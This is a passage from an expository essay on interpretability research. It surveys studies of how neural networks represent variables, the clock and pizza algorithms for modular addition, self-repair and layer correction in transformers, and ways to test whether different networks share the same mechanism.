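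Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a model followed without any interventions. Some attention heads distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from other positions. Models with heads that did this on familiar sequences usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. But disabling the heads showed that some types had been suppressing the nesting rule rather than supporting it. Li and colleagues also trained 79 transformers to turn English statements into questions. A similar attention pattern predicted which rule these models followed, but disabling it did not change their behaviour on unfamiliar sentences.

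Huang and colleagues predicted which answers of a single model would be right, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many models had learned, so their results can both hold even though they seem to conflict. An attention pattern can be a sign that a model has learned about nesting even if the pattern doesn't produce the model's answers, just as a barometer can forecast a storm without causing it. But the pattern may be a proxy that stops working in models with a different architecture or training data.

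### How training makes directions reusable

If native variables depend on how a system learns, it would help to know when learning produces a variable that works across contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study this for a network that sees red and blue squares and circles. For each colour, they subtract the average activation for circles from the average for squares, which gives two directions for shape, u_red and u_blue. They define abstraction as the cosine of the angle between them:

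α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖).

If α is 1, shape has the same direction for both colours, and if α is 0, the two directions are at right angles. This matters for assigning new inputs to cells. Suppose a probe learns to recognise shape from red objects only. Its error rate on blue objects is approximately

Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ),

where σ is the spread of the blue objects along the probe's direction and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. If the average blue square and the average blue circle are 4σ apart, the probe is wrong about 2% of the time when α is 1, 16% when it is 0.5, and half the time when it is 0.

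For a simple network without non-linear rules, Yang and colleagues worked out exactly how α changes during training. Let ν be how strongly the data vary with particular combinations of shape and colour, divided by how strongly they vary with shape itself. If ν_x is this ratio for the inputs and ν_y is the ratio for the outputs that the network has to produce, then α ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

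If ν_x is 1 and ν_y is 0.04, for example, α ends at about 0.67. If the labels record shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α ends at 1 regardless of the inputs. Labels for predicting the next word don't separate features that cleanly. During training, α can also rise above its final value, and if the network starts with very small weights, α can stay near 1 for a long time before falling. Adding layers raises the final value of α if the required outputs are more abstract than the inputs.

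One might expect non-linear rules such as ReLU to improve abstraction, since they make networks so much more capable. Yang and colleagues proved that they generally weaken it. Here is a small example with two neurons:

| Object | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, −3) | (1, 0) |
| Red square | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue square | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) |

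Before ReLU, the difference between a square and a circle is (2, 2) for both colours, so α is 1. After ReLU, it is (2, 0) for red and (0, 2) for blue, so α is 0, and a probe trained on red shapes would be useless for blue ones. With other numbers, ReLU can make a pair of neurons more abstract. The theorem concerns infinitely wide layers whose data are symmetric between the two shapes and between the two colours. For these layers, ReLU and a smoother S-shaped rule both multiply α by a factor between 0 and 1. With ReLU, clean labels no longer guarantee that α ends at 1, because the result depends more on the inputs.

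Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on two large models by removing the non-linear rule from the block just before the activations they measured. In every layer of DINOv3, an image model, this raised abstraction for shape or left it unchanged. In Gemma 4 E2B, a language model, they tested 18 concepts such as "English or Spanish", each with 80 pairs of words such as "man" and "hombre". Abstraction rose for all 18, and probes generalised at least as well for 17, although accuracy improved by only about one percentage point on average.

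The agreement is encouraging for a theory derived from such simple networks. But α measures how consistently a variable is laid out, not whether later layers use it, and the original network may not use a direction that a probe reads better in an altered network. The theory gives "native" some independent meaning because it predicts from the data and the architecture which directions training will make reusable. So far, it makes these predictions for two concepts with two values each.

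### Regular for whom?

The task with ten symbols was easy for a learner that already had the groups "same" and "different", and one can argue that every regularity depends on an observer in this way. We consider pressure a natural variable because it helps us predict other macrovariables that we already track, such as temperature or whether a person in the room will survive, but nothing in the microstates alone singles these out. We are macroscopic patterns ourselves, so we tend to notice the groupings that affect patterns like us. A universe that looks random to us might be full of laws for observers who group its microstates differently.

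Some of this is clearly right. Suppose someone labels each of the 10,000 inputs "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. We would see no pattern in the labels. But an observer who happens to list all the "yes" inputs before all the "no" inputs only has to learn where the list switches from "yes" to "no", for which the formula above gives 245 examples.

However, this observer's list contains almost all the information in the rule, and it would be useless for the next set of coin tosses. The formula guarantees success after 1,000 examples only if the observer considers at most about 2⁶⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible rules. Any such observer has to leave out nearly all of them, whatever its groupings. Which rules look regular depends on the observer, but no observer can find regularity everywhere, so success on new cases is evidence that an observer's groupings match the world.

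Observers also cannot choose whether a grouping works. For the molecules in two chambers, the number on the left gives the probabilities of its own next value, but the red-blue grouping does not do the same for its own. Someone could relabel the past states of a messy universe until they obeyed any law, as Putnam did with the states of a rock, but those labels would not determine how to classify the next state. The hypothetical observers could predict their universe only if its dynamics allowed groupings whose present values carry information about later ones.

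The argument is more persuasive about which effects to study. People who care about nested brackets will test for nesting, and may never check whether a network has sorted some of its inputs by their first symbol.

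## Comparisons of networks that do the same thing in different ways

The small transformers that learned to accept or reject bracket sequences gave the same answers on familiar sequences but followed different rules on unfamiliar ones. Two networks can also give the same output for every possible input and still differ inside. Some of these differences are trivial, but others mean that an explanation of one network is false of the other.

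### Harmless differences between weights

Some networks use the function tanh in place of ReLU. It maps any number to one between −1 and 1, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Suppose a tanh unit has an incoming weight of 2, a constant of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, so it contributes 3 tanh(2x + 1) to the output. If we reverse all three signs, it contributes −3 tanh(−2x − 1), which equals 3 tanh(2x + 1) for every x.

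We can do this to any unit in a layer, and we can also reorder the units. Three units have 3! = 6 orders and 2³ = 8 combinations of signs, so 6 × 8 = 48 settings of the weights compute the same function, if no unit is idle or a copy of another. For ten units, there are about 3.7 billion.

Comparing two such networks weight by weight would be misleading. The average of (2, 1, 3) and (−2, −1, −3) is (0, 0, 0), so averaging the weights of two equivalent units produces a unit that does nothing. But once we match the units and undo the sign changes, every intermediate value and every intervention in one network has a counterpart in the other. An explanation of one of the 48 networks therefore also explains the others. If two networks use different algorithms, no reordering of units or change of sign will make their intermediate values match.

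### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers began to ask how often this happens after studying modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had found a network that did it by adding angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer to add numbers modulo 59, as if on a clock with 59 hours. One kind had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. Both learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles, but used the circles differently.

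The network with ordinary attention added the angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do. The network with constant attention averaged the two points. The midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum of the angles, or directly opposite, so doubling the midpoint's angle gives the sum. Doubling requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm, because the midpoints for each answer fall in a pair of opposite slices of the circle.

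On a 12-hour clock, all four of these sums equal 2:

| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Distance of midpoint from centre | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° | 1 | 60°, or 2 o'clock |
| 6 + 8 | 210° | 0.87 | 420°, or 2 o'clock |
| 9 + 5 | 210° | 0.5 | 420°, or 2 o'clock |
| 10 + 4 | None | 0 | None |

The pizza algorithm fails on 10 + 4 because the numbers are opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, but their sum is 12, so the midpoint doesn't determine the sum. A network can avoid this failure by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. The other network's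 accuracy with three circles was 100%.

The two algorithms also give different scores to each possible answer c. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores from one circle are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For each of three circles, the pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores. The clock formula still accounted for about 75%, so the wrong algorithm can fit a network's output fairly well.

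Averaging treats the two numbers alike, so in a pizza network a small change to the representation of either number should affect the scores in the same way. In a separate test, Zhong and colleagues measured the similarity of the two effects on a scale where 1 means identical, and found 0.99 for constant attention and 0.33 for ordinary attention. They also varied the strength of attention between the two designs and found sharp transitions from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect pizza algorithms in parallel.

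The doubling step of the pizza algorithm was less well understood. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running every possible input through that part of the network, which shows what the part computes but not how.

### One algorithm or two?

In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use one general method to solve a family of such tasks, including modular addition and combining permutations, which are reorderings of a list. But Stander and colleagues found a different kind of circuit in networks trained on permutations under the same conditions. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the idea of a universal solution looked untenable by this point.

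They nevertheless defend it at a more abstract level, using the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us find 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock from its remainders. The total leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10, and only 2 is in both lists.

This does not work exactly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version, in which each neuron responds most strongly to a set of roughly interchangeable numbers, and neurons with different spacings, or frequencies, together identify the answer. Their formula implies that on a 59-hour clock, six random frequencies are enough to give the right answer, with 95% probability, a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score. On a 5,900-hour clock, nine are enough. In trained networks, the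 number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of hours, whether they were clock networks, pizza networks or simpler networks without attention. After the researchers adjusted for frequency, neurons from all three looked much the same.

This is good evidence that the clock and the pizza are two realisers of one more abstract procedure, though they still differ in ways that matter for some purposes, as octopus and primate eyes do. Knowing the sum is enough to explain the network's answer. It is also enough to explain the score an ideal clock gives the right answer, but not the score an ideal pizza gives it. With one circle, an ideal pizza scores the right answer to 1 + 1 twice as high as the right answer to 9 + 5. Predicting which inputs will fail first if the network loses a circle also requires knowing which algorithm it uses.

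### Self-repair

A single network can also have more than one way of producing an answer. This affects one of the most common experiments on networks, removing a part to see what goes wrong. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave 1,209 unfinished statements of fact to a language model with seven billion weights. One statement was about the sport that Honus Wagner played.

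Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, from which the model calculates a score for every possible next word. McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of a layer in two ways:

- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred word, with everything else held fixed.
- The total effect is how much that score changes if we replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the later layers respond.

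For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also deprive later layers of information they need. But when McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the preferred word also lowered it less when an earlier layer had not raised it.

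In the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, which measures one word and not the model's whole output. For example, removing a layer that contributes 10 points would lower the score by only 3, so an experimenter who sees only the final score would badly underestimate the layer's contribution.

Earlier researchers had seen similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small and suspected that it was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the model in this study was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident and so reward it for having backups, but they describe this as conjecture.

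If removing a part changes nothing, the part may be useless, another part may have replaced it, or a later part may normally cancel it. This is one reason the result was inconclusive when Llama could still add after researchers removed the plane that seemed to hold a carry. Measuring a layer's direct effect avoids the problem of backups, but misses whatever the layer does through later layers. Early layers had almost no direct effect, yet removing them did great damage. An experimenter therefore needs both measures, and must also check how the later layers change.

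### Layers that correct each other

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that some of this correction happens all the time, even when nothing has been removed. The paper compared what successive layers add to the running total in seven families of open models. In five of them, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2, while the typical size for two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions is only about 0.016.

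Two observations suggest that models learn this pattern of correction. It was absent 5% of the way through the training of one model, OLMo 7B, and had begun to appear at 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added something similar in its place. This resembles self-repair, although they caution that it may have a different cause. GPT-2 has backups but lacks this correction, so backup and correction cannot be entirely the same mechanism.

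The correction is selective, with the next layer cancelling the previous layer's contribution almost completely along some directions and amplifying it along others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, which has gathered more context, removes those that do not fit. For instance, at the "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this hypothesis, but the measurements alone give reason for caution about features found in a single layer, since the next layer may remove them before they affect anything else.

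### An objection to explanation by parts

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain a network's behaviour by breaking it down into causal parts. Some AI safety researchers argue that multiple realisability limits how far this can succeed. If one layer can take over from another, a behaviour does not belong to any particular layer. There is also evidence that a model's activations can change a great deal while its behaviour stays the same. An explanation that names specific parts or activation patterns might therefore stop being correct once the network produces the same behaviour in another way. These researchers expect the problem to grow as models become larger.

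This is a serious objection to explanations such as "layer 18 recalls the sport". It is much weaker against explanations in terms of macrovariables, which are supposed to still apply when the realiser changes. The molecules of a gas constantly rearrange themselves, and nobody thinks this limits what temperature can explain. If the backup layer supplies the same value of the variable "sport", and later layers use it in the same way, then "the model recalls the sport and then names it" is still a correct causal explanation without the original layer.

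McGrath and colleagues did not establish whether the backup supplies the same variable, because they measured effects on the score of a word. They point out that the backup layer might also replace the missing features, or might only raise the score. Researchers could test this by locating the variable in the intact model, removing the original layer, and checking whether the variable still has the right value and whether changing it still changes the answer.

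This test would be fair only if the macrovariable and its alignment map were fixed before anything was removed. Otherwise a defender could always save the variable by adding the new activation patterns to its cell, making it another of Fodor's lists joined by "or". If a variable fixed in advance keeps working through many changes that preserve the behaviour, the objection fails for that variable. If the variable stops working while the behaviour is preserved, the objection is right. The answer could well differ between behaviours.

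### Testing for a shared interpretation

Researchers would normally have to work out what each network is doing before comparing them in this way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without having to state it. An interpretation here is a high-level causal model that abstracts the network's circuit, and its implementations are all the circuits it abstracts under the permitted alignment maps. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

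Exact equivalence is rare, so the paper measures the distance between the two sets of implementations. This is the greatest distance from any implementation in either set to the nearest one in the other. The paper also defines the compression of an interpretation as the greatest distance between any two of its implementations, which amounts to a measure of how multiply realisable the interpretation is.

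Nobody can list every implementation, so the test, called Congruity, works with samples:

1. Find each network's circuit for the task, and alter components outside it to create variants with the same interpretation.
2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Record whether the first variant's activations are at least as similar to its sibling's as to the other network's. Similarity means how well a linear map can predict each set of activations from the other.
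3. Do the same with the networks' roles reversed, and repeat many times.

If the networks share an interpretation, siblings should be no more alike than strangers, and each comparison should favour the sibling about half the time. If p and q are the shares of comparisons that favour the sibling in the two directions, the score is

1 − |p + q − 1|.

The score is 1 when both shares are 0.5. It falls to 0.5 when both are 0.75, and to 0 when siblings are always closer.

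The first experiment used networks whose algorithms were known because the researchers had written them. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its members, and each had 100 implementations. Scores were high for networks with the same algorithm. They averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the scores also reflected how similar different algorithms were.

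The second experiment tested GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on working out which of two people receives an object. Researchers had already found by hand that the Pythia models share a circuit that differs from GPT-2's. The scores were consistent with this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one.

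These scores need a baseline. In a third experiment, two different tasks in GPT-2, general next-word prediction and identifying parts of speech, scored 0.48 against each other, higher than the 0.43 between two ways of sorting the same list. The test also requires locating the circuit first, which is a large part of the work of interpreting a real model. The variants are all closely related to the original network, so they are a narrow sample of its possible implementations.

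The paper proves that the distance between two interpretations is at most the sum of their compressions, the difference between the networks' activations, and some error terms. This bound is therefore strong only for fairly detailed interpretations. If an interpretation is so abstract that very different networks implement it, as may be true of the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, the bound is weak even when the networks' activations are similar.

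### When hard tasks force networks to agree

The evidence so far suggests that networks have considerable freedom in how they solve a task, but there is also a theoretical argument that this freedom shrinks as tasks get harder. Cao and Yamins (2024) proposed an informal principle that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions a network of a given size can find. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns this principle into theorems about two kinds of alignment between networks. Two layers, one from each network, are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one layer's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from order and scale.

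ReLU makes weak alignment a much stricter condition than it seems. Suppose one network applies ReLU to z₁ and z₂, and another applies it to z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Before ReLU, a linear map turns either pair into the other. After ReLU, the first network's activations bend where z₁ or z₂ is zero, while the second's bend along the diagonals. A linear map cannot move a bend, so the networks no longer match. If two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, their bends must be in the same places, so the units that produce them are the same apart from order and scale.

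This applies only to units that the task uses, meaning that the inputs take the unit's total both above and below zero and the next layer reads the result. If a layer has d units and the task cannot be solved with fewer than m used ones, at least a share m/d of the layer's units must match. In a layer of 100 units, at least 80% must match if the task needs 80 units, but only 5% are guaranteed to match if it needs five.

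A second theorem covers networks that are weakly aligned at their last layer and contain no redundant units. Two such networks are strongly aligned at their earlier layers, except for a vanishingly small part of all possible weight settings. In transformers, this result for individual units applies inside the attention and feed-forward parts. It doesn't apply to the running total to which those parts add their outputs, where the networks are only weakly aligned. This fits the experience of researchers who look for directions in the running total instead of single neurons.

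Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks, and between networks and brains, is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks. The theorems support this, but they don't show that real networks are minimal or that training tends to avoid the exceptional settings, and Yamins and Nayebi say both assumptions still need testing. In practice, networks often have many more units than their task requires, and the guarantee is weak for those networks.

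The clock and the pizza are consistent with the second theorem, which applies only if the two networks' scores are linearly related on every input. The pizza's extra factor rules this out. Giving the same answers is a much weaker condition, and it does not guarantee that the networks are alike inside.

### Noise and sample size

The difficulty of the task is not the only thing that determines how alike two networks become. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples of noisy data from the same source. For a simple linear network, they derived a formula for the correlation between what the two networks learn. Let S be the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and α the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. The correlation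 is

S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1,
αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

| Examples per input dimension (α) | Correlation when S = 1 | Correlation when S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Less noise makes the networks more alike, except when α is exactly 1, where the correlation is zero at any noise level. As more data raises α from zero, the correlation first rises, then falls to zero at α = 1, and then rises again. There is a zero at α = 1 because each network has barely enough freedom to fit all its training examples, including their noise, so its own sample distorts it. The formula assumes that the two samples vary along the same directions and that training starts from small weights, but it matched simulations.

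Umar and Laio found the same pattern in networks with ReLU and in image classifiers that had learned from partly wrong labels, although there the similarity did not fall to zero. They measured similarity by whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. Similarity did not track performance. With plenty of data, networks trained on noisier examples did about as well on new examples as those trained on cleaner ones, but they were less similar to one another.

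Noise can therefore make two networks look different even if they follow the same procedure. Congruity does not control for this, because siblings are altered copies of one trained network and share any noise it picked up in training. The Pythia models were also trained on different text from GPT-2, so the gap between the two families may be due to the data as well as the circuits. A useful control would be to train a second GPT-2 from scratch on other text and score it against the first.
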